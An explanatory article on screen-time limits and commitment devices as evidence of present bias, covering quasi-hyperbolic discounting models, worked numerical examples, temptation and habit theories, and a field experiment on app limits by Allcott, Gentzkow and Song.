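# Demand for screen-time limits and commitment devices as evidence of present bias

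## Screen-time limits and the idea of present bias

A screen-time limit is a cap that a person sets in advance on their own use of a phone, app or website. Apple, Google and TikTok build such limits into their products, and smaller companies sell stricter ones. Economists became interested in these limits because of an older idea called present bias, which is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, and so to do more of a tempting thing than one would have chosen in advance. People who know they have this bias have a reason to restrict their own later choices, and a limit on an app looks like such a restriction.

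Suppose a person sets a 30-minute daily limit at breakfast on Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos. At eleven that night, they reach the limit and a message appears. Users can dismiss or ignore the limit, according to Google's *Set a Shorts feed limit*, and this person dismisses it and watches for another forty minutes. Does the choice at breakfast or the one at eleven show what the person wants?

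Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, but that method gives no clear answer when a person's choices conflict, as when someone sets a screen-time limit in the morning and overrides it at night. The morning choice may deserve more weight because the person was away from the feed and could consider the evening as a whole. What someone wants for themselves under those conditions is their reflective preference. However, by night the person knew how the day had gone and how good the videos were, which is a reason to favor the later choice. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of research on self-imposed restrictions, describes a similar conflict. Before a ten-mile training run, Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She believes at the start that the run is worth the effort, but she may change her mind on the road. Her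 two choices alone cannot settle which belief is right, and Bryan and colleagues think it natural that she knows more about how much effort running takes while she is doing it.

### A bias towards now

The standard model of present bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, takes one side of this dispute. It writes the value that a person at time t sees in the present and future together as

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

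where u_t is the pleasure felt in period t, or the pain if the number is negative. The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience and applies again for each further period of delay. The factor β applies once, to everything after the present moment. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to the exponential discounting of older economics, under which a person ranks two future dates the same way however close they come. If β is below 1, the ranking can flip.

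In a lecture, the economist Laibson (2018) set β at one half and δ at 1 to build intuition, and the same values can be used for the Shorts feed. Suppose the forty extra minutes bring 6 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of tiredness tomorrow. At breakfast both are in the future, so both count for half. The net value is 3 − 4 = −1, and the person wants to stop at the limit. At eleven that night the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the tiredness still counts for half. The net value is now 6 − 4 = +2, and the person carries on, despite having learned nothing new and finding the videos no better than expected. With these values, any pleasure between 4 and 8 units produces the reversal. Above 8 units, the person would have approved of the late night in advance, so not all evening scrolling is a lapse under the model.

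A lower δ could not replace β in explaining short-term impatience. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show why with an imaginary person, Johnny, who cares 1 percent more about his utility today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, that 1 percent would compound over 365 days to a discount factor of 0.026, and he would care roughly 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat any noticeable impatience over a day or a week as evidence of present bias.

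How a person responds to present bias depends on whether they anticipate it. Economists write β̂ for the β that someone believes they will have later. A sophisticated person has β̂ equal to β, and at breakfast correctly predicts the forty extra minutes. A naive person has β̂ equal to 1, expects to stop on time, and may keep expecting this every morning for years. Partial naivete covers the values in between, where a small difference in β̂ can change the prediction. In the example, someone with a β̂ of 0.9 expects to be slightly biased but still predicts stopping, because 6 is less than 0.9 times 8. Someone with a β̂ of 0.6 also underestimates their bias, but correctly predicts the extra minutes tonight, because 6 is more than 0.6 times 8.

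O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging a person's welfare with β set to 1, as the person would see it from a distance. By that standard, the late session is a loss of 2 units, so the choice made at breakfast is the one to respect. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a single criterion. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the two selves differ only in when they are asked, which Rachel's case puts in doubt.

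### How limits on oneself became evidence

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) begins with a line from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will follow it, even when everything turns out as expected. He concluded that the person generally will not, unless they discount all future dates at one constant rate. People who fail to notice this inconsistency become spendthrifts, while those who notice it can settle for a plan that allows for their later disobedience, or "precommit" by permanently closing off options or arranging a penalty for their future self.

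In the following decades psychologists found that animals, and then humans, discount rewards steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. In 1997 Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* took a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 for altruism between generations and applied it to conflict within one person. Laibson called the formula quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates the curve the psychologists had found. Laibson's consumer foresees the conflict and can keep money in a liquid account or in an illiquid asset that pays out one period after the owner decides to sell. The illiquid asset is useful to this consumer partly because the delay prevents the next period's self from spending the money immediately.

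Two years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" in *Doing It Now or Later* and systematically compared sophisticated with naive people. They also set out the inference that much of the later work on screen time relies on. They noted that researchers looking for proof of time-inconsistent preferences treat commitment devices such as Christmas savings clubs as "smoking guns", since no time-consistent preference can explain them. Only a sophisticated person would want to limit their own choices, because a naive person never worries about what they will choose later.

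By 2015, O'Donoghue and Rabin had grown wary of how other researchers used the argument, and warned against assuming that everyone who commits is present-biased and knows it. Some people commit in order to shape their own expectations, because they enjoy looking forward to something or dread disappointment. Others only appear to commit. A shopper who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be guarding against a binge, or may wrongly predict each time that one packet will be enough. Similarly, someone may set a 30-minute screen-time limit without any insight into their own bias, because they sincerely expect to want no more than 30 minutes.

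Partly for this reason, economists also look for finer measures than whether a person accepts a limit. One is the behaviour-change premium, which is how much a person would pay for an incentive to change their own behaviour, beyond what the incentive would be worth to them if they had no self-control problem.

### What stands between a person and the next video

The tools on offer differ mainly in what they put in the way of someone who has changed their mind. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

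- A usage report puts nothing in the way. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* describes one that shows daily and weekly time by type of app, how often the owner picks up the phone, and which apps send the most notifications.
- A break reminder interrupts. YouTube's version pauses the video until the viewer dismisses the message or presses play. Google switches it on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and leaves it off for adults.
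- A dismissible limit, such as the one on Shorts, changes what happens if the user does nothing. The main Shorts feed then stays paused until the next day, though the videos still turn up elsewhere in the app, as Android Authority reported when the feature came out.
- A limit with a delay makes the user wait for more. The nearest current example is an Android feature announced in May 2026. Google's *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* explains that a distracting app opens only after a ten-second pause, during which the user can set a timer, and that switching the feature off requires restarting the phone. When the timer runs out the app locks again, according to the technology journalist Cipriani (2026), in *Android's Pause Point cured my doomscrolling*, so that more time presumably costs another pause.
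- A full block closes the app. During the hours that an iPhone owner schedules as Downtime, only phone calls and chosen apps remain available, and with the setting Block At Downtime any extra time requires a passcode.
- Money at stake leaves the app open and puts a price on using it. Users of BePresent, an iPhone app, can back a screen-time goal with a sum that they lose if they overshoot. stickK offers similar contracts for any goal, with a referee, and sends the forfeited money to a friend, a charity or an organisation that the user detests.

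Laibson's illiquid asset helps explain the delay. If β discounts everything except the present moment, a person who must ask for extra time one period ahead applies the same discount to the videos and the tiredness, as she would at breakfast, and declines. The wait only needs to last as long as the present moment. Whether ten seconds is long enough has to be tested, because the formula doesn't define how long that moment is.

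The main distinction in this list is between soft limits, which the user can dismiss or extend on the spot, and hard limits, which nobody can lift immediately when the time runs out. Apple's block is soft if the owner knows the passcode, which takes seconds to enter, and hard if only a friend knows it. Bryan and colleagues instead call a commitment hard if its cost is material and soft if its cost is only psychological, so a BePresent stake is hard by their definition even though the app never closes. How well a stake works as a limit depends on its size, so its place at the end of the list is approximate.

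A commitment device is an arrangement that a person makes to restrict or penalise their own later choices, with no other benefit. Some items on the list do not fit this definition. People without any self-control problem might want a report for the information it supplies, or a reminder in case they lose track of time. Bryan and colleagues go further and hold that the terms of an arrangement are never enough to classify it, because the motive also matters. A season ticket to the opera may be a commitment device if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband from a football game.

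### Four ways for a limit to succeed or fail

When people ask whether limits work, they may mean any of four quantities: take-up (the share of people offered a tool who turn it on), the share who keep it on, the share who stay within it, and the benefit, if any, to those who do. Someone can turn on a limit without staying within it or keeping it on. Cipriani, for example, once set a two-hour daily limit on social media apps, which counts as take-up. Each time the two hours ran out, Cipriani tapped the bypass button, entered the passcode and went back to scrolling. Each such tap is an override, which means dismissing, extending, raising or removing a limit one set earlier. Cipriani eventually turned the limits off. Researchers counting users on the first day would have recorded Cipriani as someone who wanted less social media, but some time later they would have found no limit in place.

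Pause Point worked better for Cipriani, whose time on Facebook and Instagram fell from a few hours a day to zero for three days. On the fourth day, Cipriani chose a five-minute session and left when it ended. This is an example of someone staying within a limit, but it comes from one enthusiastic user in the first days with a new feature, so it is little evidence of whether people keep their limits in place over time.

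Staying within a limit also means little unless the limit is binding, that is, low enough to prevent some use that would otherwise have happened. A two-hour cap has no effect on someone who watches for forty minutes. In iOS 27, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, owners can look up their average daily use of a category of apps in the same menu where they set its limit, which makes it easy to choose a cap that binds or one that does not. People can also break a limit and still reduce their use. Someone who used to stop at 90 minutes, but now overrides a 30-minute limit and stops at 50, has cut their use by almost half.

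Benefit is the hardest of the four to observe, because less time on an app is a gain only if the time was worth less than whatever replaced it. Rachel's contract can leave her worse off if she walks anyway and loses the $1,000, or if she runs to keep the money when running was a bad idea. A person with money staked on their screen time faces the same two risks. If they stay under the limit when using the app would have been better, the drop in logged minutes will still look like a success.

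### A choice about future choices

A recommender chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or return to. The code that the social network X has published for its For You feed is typical. A model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in various ways, and a weighted combination of these estimates gives the post its score. The model's input includes the user's past engagement, and it predicts fifteen reactions, according to the trade publication PPC Land. These include likes, replies, clicks and time spent on a post, as well as negative reactions such as blocking the author or marking a post "not interested", but none of them is setting a limit on one's own use. Such a system therefore treats the forty minutes of use after eleven o'clock as more evidence of what holds the person's attention.

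Platforms accept some direct instructions. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, clicking "Show less" under a Facebook post temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it. But the user is still judging a particular item while it is on the screen. With the breakfast limit, the person caps their total watching later that day, hours before the feed appears. If they are sophisticated, they do so because they expect to want to watch more than the limit allows when the time comes. A recommender that learns by predicting the next choice has no obvious way to use such a signal. The limit may well be wrong as a forecast of what the user will do, and treating it as an instruction conflicts with the behaviour from which the recommender learns nearly everything else.

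## What theory predicts about who will want a limit

The theory of present bias predicts that a limit is valuable only to people who expect to overuse the app, and that its value depends on how much overuse they expect. Suppose that x hours on an app in one evening give 4x − x²/2 units of pleasure at the time, so that each hour adds less than the one before, and cause 2x units of tiredness the next day. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

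At breakfast β has no effect on the plan, so the person wants the number of hours, x, that maximises 4x − x²/2 − 2x. This is 2 hours, worth 2 units. In the evening β halves only the tiredness, so the person maximises 4x − x²/2 − x and stays for 3 hours. By the breakfast standard, 3 hours are worth 1.5 units, so the third hour is a loss of 0.5 units.

A hard limit at 2 hours would prevent that loss. A sophisticated person correctly expects to stay for 3 hours and values the limit at 0.5. A partly naive person with a β̂ of 0.75 expects to stay for 2.5 hours and values it at 0.125. A naive person expects to leave after 2 hours and values it at zero. All three will actually stay for 3 hours, so the limit would benefit them equally.

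For any β̂, the person expects to overshoot by 2(1 − β̂) hours and values the limit at 2(1 − β̂)². Because of the square, someone who foresees half of their bias puts only a quarter of the true value on the limit. This valuation depends only on β̂, so a person with a mild bias (β = 0.75) who is fully aware of it would value the limit at 0.125, the same as the partly naive person with the stronger bias. The amount people offer for a limit therefore measures the bias they believe they have.

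What a person will give up for a limit also depends on when they feel the loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it most natural to assume that spending money reduces later consumption, whenever the payment is made. β then shrinks the price and the benefit equally, so the sophisticated person would pay up to 0.5. But the nuisance of setting up a limit is immediate and counts in full, so at breakfast the same person would put up with only 0.25 units of it to protect that one evening.

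### Limits that give way

These values assume a hard limit. If the person can dismiss the limit without effort or penalty, they will do so every evening, and a sophisticated person, who foresees this, has no reason to set it.

Now suppose that dismissing the limit is a small, immediate nuisance. By the evening standard, 3 hours are worth 4.5 units and 2 hours are worth 4, so only a nuisance of more than 0.5 would make the person stop. The partly naive person believes that anything above 0.125 would be enough. If the limit on offer has a nuisance of 0.2, the sophisticated person declines it, knowing that it will fail. The partly naive person accepts it, expecting to gain 0.125 an evening, but overrides it each time. They stay for 3 hours and also suffer the nuisance, so they end up worse off than they would be without a limit.

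The usual inference that anyone who sets a limit understands their own bias holds for hard limits but can fail for soft ones. If a limit is weak enough, the people who turn it on are those who underestimate how strong their bias is.

### Evenings that differ

A person at breakfast can't know whether the evening will bring a dull feed or a live broadcast that all their friends are watching. We can model this by replacing the 4 in the formula, so far the same every evening, with 4 + s on good evenings and 4 − s on dull ones. The two are equally likely, and the person learns which it is only that evening. Judged at breakfast, the right amount is 2 + s hours on a good evening and 2 − s on a dull one. Without a limit, the person will stay an hour longer than that in both cases, so the loss is still 0.5.

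A fixed 2-hour cap limits overuse but is the same every evening. It stops the person s hours too early on a good evening and allows s hours too many on a dull one. Either error causes a loss of s²/2, so the cap is better than nothing only if s is below 1. Above 1, it no longer binds on dull evenings and does more harm than good on good ones. A partly naive person, who expects to lose just 0.125 without a cap, wants it only if s is below 0.5. A naive person expects the cap to cut good evenings short and make no difference on dull ones, and so does not want it.

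A looser cap, at 2 + s hours, still helps however large s is. It ends good evenings exactly when the person would have chosen at breakfast, and it never makes a dull evening worse. If s is 0.8, the sophisticated person loses 0.5 on average with no cap, 0.32 with a cap at 2 hours and 0.25 with a cap at 2.8. The partly naive person rejects the 2-hour cap but accepts the looser one. They expect it to reduce their loss by about 0.06 an evening, and it reduces it by 0.25.

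Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied the same trade-off for saving in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. In their model, a person learns how much they value spending on a given day only when that day arrives, and nobody else can verify it. A contract therefore can't allow more spending only on the days when the person values it more, so the earlier self has to decide in advance which options to leave open. For a wide class of assumptions about how tastes vary, they show that the best choice is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. This amounts to a cap on spending, and a daily limit on an app has the same form.

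The same reasoning applies to apps. When someone spends a moderate amount of time on one, the earlier self can't tell whether they gave in to temptation or had a good reason, because a person with a stronger taste and no bias would have spent the same. Above a certain amount, no possible taste could justify the time, so the freedom to go over it has no value. In the two-evening example, that amount is 2 + s hours, and the person would never have approved more at breakfast.

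Amador and colleagues also find that the best minimum rises as β falls, so people with a stronger bias should choose stricter limits. But the level of a limit does not measure β, because the best limit also depends on how much the person's evenings vary and how much they enjoy the app. If the 4 can take any value between 4 − s and 4 + s with equal probability, the best cap equals the average number of hours the person would have wanted, seen from breakfast, on the evenings when the cap binds. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 and an s of 1.5 chooses 2.5 hours, and so does one with a β of 0.75 and an s of 1, whose bias is half as strong. Someone who enjoys the app more, with an average of 5 instead of 4, sets the limit an hour higher even if their bias is the same. If evenings never vary, everyone who foresees any overuse chooses exactly 2 hours, whatever their β.

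### Why few people pay to bind themselves

If many people are present-biased and at least partly aware of it, one might expect a large market for devices that restrict their owners. Laibson could name only a few that behavioural economists had not created, including website blockers such as Freedom and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand (*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, 2018). Many people also delete apps to stop themselves using them. Laibson deleted a chess app for this reason and estimates that it saved him thousands of hours.

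*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson 2015) offers an explanation with a numerical example. A person with a β of 0.7 has a task that takes an hour. That hour costs $20 on average, but the cost varies from day to day with what else the person could be doing. Each day of delay costs $5. Laibson has in mind a worker who keeps putting off joining a retirement plan and so loses $1,825 a year in employer contributions. Before the first day, the worker may commit to doing the task on that day, whatever the hour turns out to cost.

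Suppose the hour may cost anything from nothing to $40, with a standard deviation of $11.55. Under Laibson's equations, even a sophisticated worker then prefers to stay free. With the commitment, the task costs $20 on average. Without it, the worker waits for an hour that costs less than about $14.70, and the total averages about $16, including the losses from delay. A worker with no present bias would accept any hour below $20, for an average total of $15. Present bias therefore costs this worker about $1, and preventing it with the commitment would cost $4.

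The result depends partly on how much the cost of the hour varies, because the worker gains more by choosing the day when it varies more. It also depends on the cost of delay. In this example, a sophisticated worker commits only if a day's delay costs between about $11 and $37. Below that range waiting is cheap, and above it the worker expects to act at once anyway. Partial naivete narrows the range to about $15 to $27 when β̂ is 0.85, and the range disappears when β̂ reaches 1.

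The last quantity is the direct price of the commitment, including the trouble of arranging it, which Laibson roughly estimates at $5. That price would remove nearly all demand. With the same variation in the cost of the hour, a commitment never saves the sophisticated worker more than about $2, no matter how much delay costs. At a price of $3.53, a worker with a β̂ of 0.85 won't commit even if the cost of the hour hardly varies.

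Even a small price can greatly reduce demand for commitment. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer 2011), a survey of theories in this area, describes an experiment by the economist Casari. He first identified people who preferred a larger, later payment when both dates were far off but switched to the smaller one when it was close. He then let them commit to the larger payment of $110. When commitment was free, 61.5 percent chose it, but only 17.9 percent did when it cost $2.

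Laibson expects free or nearly free commitments to attract users, and the limits built into phones are free. Unlike in Laibson's task, the temptation returns every evening, so the effort of setting up a limit can bring repeated benefits. The calibration still makes it hard to infer much from a refusal. People who decline a limit, or who accept a free one but won't pay for one, may be as present-biased as anyone else. They may want to remain free to use the app on evenings when it is worthwhile, or may not foresee how much they will overuse it.

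Some people may also need a limit less because an institution already restricts them. In the 2018 lecture, Laibson notes that colleges block wifi in classrooms and set frequent deadlines, and that firms require progress reports, but that neither advertises these policies. A naive student would see no point in a wifi block but might well choose the college because its former students had done well.

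### Wanting a limit without ever giving in

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), unlike in the models so far, an option can make a person worse off even if they don't take it. The paper's example is someone who plans in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but craves a hamburger at noon. If both are on the menu, this person may resist the hamburger and still have a worse lunch than at a vegetarian restaurant, because resisting is unpleasant.

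Their formula gives the value of a whole menu A, meaning the set of options that will be available later:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is what option x is worth to someone who has no alternative to it, and v(x) is how tempting it is. When the time comes, the person chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. If a different option is the most tempting, exercising self-control lowers their utility by the difference in v between the two.

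In the evening example, suppose the person can stop at 2 hours or go on to 3. At breakfast, they value these evenings at 2 and 1.5 units, which serve as the values of u. Suppose also that the longer evening is more tempting by 0.3. Since this is less than the 0.5 they would lose by going on, they always stop at 2 hours. But resisting takes 0.3 units of effort, which reduces the value of the evening to 1.7. A hard limit removes the third hour as an option and restores the value to 2, so this person would pay up to 0.3 for a limit that does not change their use. A present-biased person who expected to stop at 2 hours without a limit would pay nothing for one.

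If the temptation exceeds 0.5, the person gives in, and the limit is worth 0.5, as it was to the sophisticated present-biased person. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the present-bias model as an extreme case of their own, in which self-control is so hard that the person never exercises it. In their model, the person's morning and night preferences are the same, so they do not conflict, and removing the temptation is clearly an improvement.

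A limit that changes nobody's use looks useless to a researcher who counts minutes, though it may have spared some people a nightly struggle. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, makes a similar point about smoking bans, which may help former smokers by making it easier to stay off cigarettes. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because between a quarter and a third of the subjects in Toussaert's laboratory experiment had the preferences that the temptation model describes.

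A dismissible limit, however, should not help such a person, because the third hour is still available with one tap and resisting it takes as much effort as before.

The word "temptation" also has a simpler meaning, an extra pull that the app has at the moment of use, with no discounting involved. Economists have fitted a model of this kind to phone data. In the example, a pull of 1 unit per hour leads to the same third hour as a β of 0.5, so a record of overuse isn't enough to tell which of the two caused it.

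### Habit, distraction and other people

Habit alone does not give people a reason to want a limit. Using an app today can strengthen the urge to use it tomorrow, but a person who took that fully into account would use it less tonight without needing a limit. Habit becomes a reason when past use makes resisting harder. In a later model of addiction by Gul and Pesendorfer, which Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, the temptation to take a drug weighs more heavily on someone who took it in the previous period. A limit tonight would then also make it easier to resist tomorrow evening. Habit can also create demand among people who know in the morning that using an app increases their later use but ignore this at night. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists have sometimes mistaken habits, and people's errors in predicting their own future tastes, for present bias.

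Other people overuse an app without deciding to. *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2005) presents a model of saving in which people can act automatically, which exposes them to the temptation to overspend, or use a controlled process that is immune to it. Something similar may happen when a person opens an app out of boredom and loses track of time. If they plan to stay for 2 hours but stay for 3, they lose 0.5, the same as the present-biased person. But they need only a reminder. Even one they could dismiss with one tap would be worth the full 0.5 to them, because they want to stop once they notice the time.

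A limit can also help someone deal with other people. Bryan and colleagues cite strong evidence from developing countries that people seek commitment devices because of bargaining with spouses, relatives and neighbours. They note that wanting to control others and wanting to control oneself both predict demand for the device. Someone might set a phone limit to placate a partner who complains about their scrolling, or to have an excuse for not answering messages late at night.

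Guilt and regret can make people dislike having a choice. Toussaert describes a person who would feel guilty about choosing the tempting option when a better one was available. In the evening example, this person likes a fixed 2 hours best, but would prefer even a fixed 3 hours to deciding for themselves, giving in and feeling guilty. Regret comes from what a person finds out afterwards. Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss a model in which people choose before they know what they will like, and suffer if another option would have been better. Such a person might want a limit so that they can't blame themselves for leaving early and missing something.

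Finally, some people may set a limit that they do not value. A naive person in the basic example is indifferent to a limit at 2 hours, so any small reward would persuade them to set it. O'Donoghue and Rabin see the same problem in savings accounts that restrict withdrawals. These usually pay more interest than ordinary accounts, so people who do not want to restrict themselves will open them too. An app that gives badges for setting a limit would attract such people, and so might an experiment that pays participants to accept one.

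### Telling the explanations apart

Wanting a limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for present bias. Naive people have the bias but don't want a limit, because they don't foresee needing one. Sophisticated people, who know they have the bias, also won't want the cap on offer if their evenings vary too much for it to suit them. People without the bias may still want a limit because they find resisting unpleasant, lose track of time or want to appease a partner.

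Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, reach a similar conclusion about a broader class of theories. They call preferences "present-focused" if people are more likely to choose an immediately enjoyable option when its consequences begin now than when all the consequences are equally delayed. They sort theories of such behaviour by whether a person's preferences change over time and whether the person wants commitment, and find theories with all four combinations. Even someone with stable preferences and no wish for a limit can favour the present, for instance because they doubt that a promised later reward will arrive.

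More information about each person would help. The table gives the predictions of six explanations for a person who thinks 2 hours is the right amount, in a version of the evening example with no uncertainty about the app itself.

| Explanation | Hours without a limit | Hours the person forecasts | Value of a hard 2-hour limit | Value of a limit they can dismiss at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
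| Present bias, sophisticated | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Present bias, partly naive | 3 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Present bias, naive | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resists, at a cost of 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gives in on three evenings out of five | 2.6 on average | 2.6 on average | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loses track of time, and knows it | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single column separates all six. The person who resists and the one who sometimes gives in both value a hard limit at 0.3. Lipman and Pesendorfer report a more general result by Dekel and Lipman, that a chance of giving in can explain any ranking of menus that costly self-control can explain. To tell such people apart, researchers have to see what they do, or at least expect to do, when they have no limit.

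Ordinary records seldom show whether people who want a limit would resist temptation without one, because those who can set a limit usually do. Toussaert asked people to rank menus of options and predict their own choice, then partly randomized which menu they received. Some people who had asked for a restriction did not get one, so Toussaert could see whether they resisted.

Researchers can separate sophisticated from naive people by comparing each person's forecast of their screen time with what they go on to do. A single evening is not enough, since a person who forecasts well may still be wrong on an unusual night. The economist Le Yaouanq has proposed a measure of individual naivete that allows for this uncertainty.

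An easily dismissed reminder helps identify people who lose track of time. Researchers could look for social motives by varying whether anyone else knows about the limit. To test for habit, they could check whether people value a limit less after several weeks of light use, as they should if the temptation has weakened. Preferring a fixed 3 hours to a free choice should be a sign of guilt.

Researchers could also look for present bias without offering limits, by asking people at breakfast how long they want to spend on an app and asking again in the evening. But the evening answer may differ because of what people learned during the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study such comparisons when each person has one best amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. They find that the data rule out consistent preferences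 only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one.

In the example with good and dull evenings, such a pair exists as long as s is below 1. If s is 0.8, the person prefers 2 hours to 2.2 at breakfast but prefers 2.2 every evening, good or dull. If s is above 1, no pair always flips, even though β is still 0.5 and the person still stays an hour too long every time. Strack and Taubinsky add that researchers can identify inconsistency where people's preferences over the alternatives can be "priced out". For screen time, this suggests attaching money to the hours, as measures of the behaviour-change premium do.

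## Field experiments that offered people limits on apps and websites

The most complete test of screen-time limits so far ran in the United States from March to July 2020. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 adults with Android phones, let a randomly chosen 60 percent set daily limits on their apps, and tracked everyone's use for 12 weeks. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The experiment measured about half of that effect directly, and the rest comes from a model.

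The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram without mentioning phones or social media. About 3.3 million people saw an advertisement, and 26,101 clicked. Participants had to live in the United States, be between 18 and 64, and regularly use only one smartphone, an Android. They also had to install Phone Dashboard, an app made for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. After a baseline survey, the researchers dropped 1,912 people who had failed checks on data quality or who already used another app to limit their phone use. They analysed the 1,933 people who stayed to the end, including 1,150 in the group with limits.

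Everyone could see their own screen time in Phone Dashboard, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the limits rather than the tracking. People in the limit group could set a separate daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit for the current day. Phone Dashboard warned people five minutes and one minute before their time ran out, then closed the app.

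A second random draw determined what people could do next. A fifth of the group could "snooze" the limit immediately and choose how many extra minutes they wanted. Three other fifths had to wait 2, 5 and 20 minutes first, respectively, and the last fifth could not snooze at all. The version with no wait is a soft limit, and the other four are hard limits. To keep people from uninstalling the app, the researchers also let them opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4 percent did.

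The published results combine all five versions of the limit, so they do not show how much its strictness matters. Allcott and colleagues left that comparison for another paper. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, that this paper, "Flexibility through Delay", was still in preparation in June 2026. They expect short delays to work like Laibson's illiquid asset if temptation fades within minutes, while leaving people free to continue if they have a good reason. So far, an appendix by Allcott and colleagues shows only that the stricter versions did not cause people to drop out of the study. Between 93 and 95 percent completed the final survey in every version.

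Other evidence on short waits comes from One Sec, an app that makes people wait before a distracting app opens and offers to cancel the opening. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that actual openings fell by 57 percent over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 people. That figure measures openings, not minutes of use, and does not separate the effect of the wait from that of the offer to cancel.

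### What people did with the limits

To judge whether a limit mattered, Allcott and colleagues calculated how much of a person's use before the experiment it would have cut off. Suppose someone spent 30, 50 and 70 minutes on Facebook on three days and then set a limit of 40 minutes. The limit would have removed 0, 10 and 30 minutes, or about 13 minutes a day on average. They counted a limit as binding if this average was above zero.

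By that standard, 89 percent of the group set a binding limit at some point. In the last three weeks of the experiment, 78 percent still had one, even though the final survey had been more than three weeks earlier. Both figures include people who exceeded their limits. The limits would have cut people's earlier use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps. Actual use fell by much less, mainly because people snoozed the limits.

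The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day before the experiment. Access to limits reduced this use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with the group that had no limits. This average includes people who were offered the tool but never used it. The reduction was about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 19 in the last week.

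About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes. Participants also reported using the six apps for about 4 minutes more on other devices, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The 22-minute figure therefore overstates the benefit for someone who wanted to use their phone less overall, though someone who specifically wanted to spend less time on Facebook may be content with the result.

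People with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended, and their use came closer to what they considered ideal. Their general well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change.

On the third survey, people in the limit group chose between keeping the tool for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep it, or 20 cents a day. About 58 percent would give up some money, and 20 percent would give up more than $10. Many people therefore used a free limit they would not have paid for, which fits Laibson's argument that even a small price removes much of the demand. The researchers carried out the choices of only about one participant in 500, whom they had picked at random.

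### From 24 minutes to 31 percent

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues built a model with two parts, temptation and habit. Leaving out prices, the value in dollars that a person sees in advance in spending x hours a day on the six apps is

u(x) = ξx + ζsx + (η/2)x²

where ξ is the basic appeal of the apps and s is a stock of past use. The term ζsx makes an hour more valuable to someone who has recently used the apps a lot. Because η is negative, each hour adds less than the one before. When the moment comes, the person acts as if the value were u(x) + γx. Temptation therefore adds γ dollars to the appeal of every hour. This replaces the β of the standard model, and the authors chose it because it suits a single tempting good and leads to simpler equations.

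They estimated γ using a second treatment. A random quarter of participants, chosen independently of the limits, could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If demand is linear, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect as the limits, because $1.09 is roughly 24.3/56 of $2.50. Assuming that limits remove temptation completely and do nothing else, γ is therefore $1.09 an hour.

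The payments also provided evidence of habit formation. People who had received them used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The authors infer from this decline that an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. The increases across all later periods add up to about 0.49 minutes a day.

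If a person's use has settled at a steady level, about half of each minute therefore comes from the habit that earlier use created. Removing temptation permanently would lower use directly and then lower it further as the habit weakened. The total reduction is

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 percent of 153 minutes. Without the adjustment for habit, the reduction would be 24.3 minutes, or 16 percent.

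Individual participants differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

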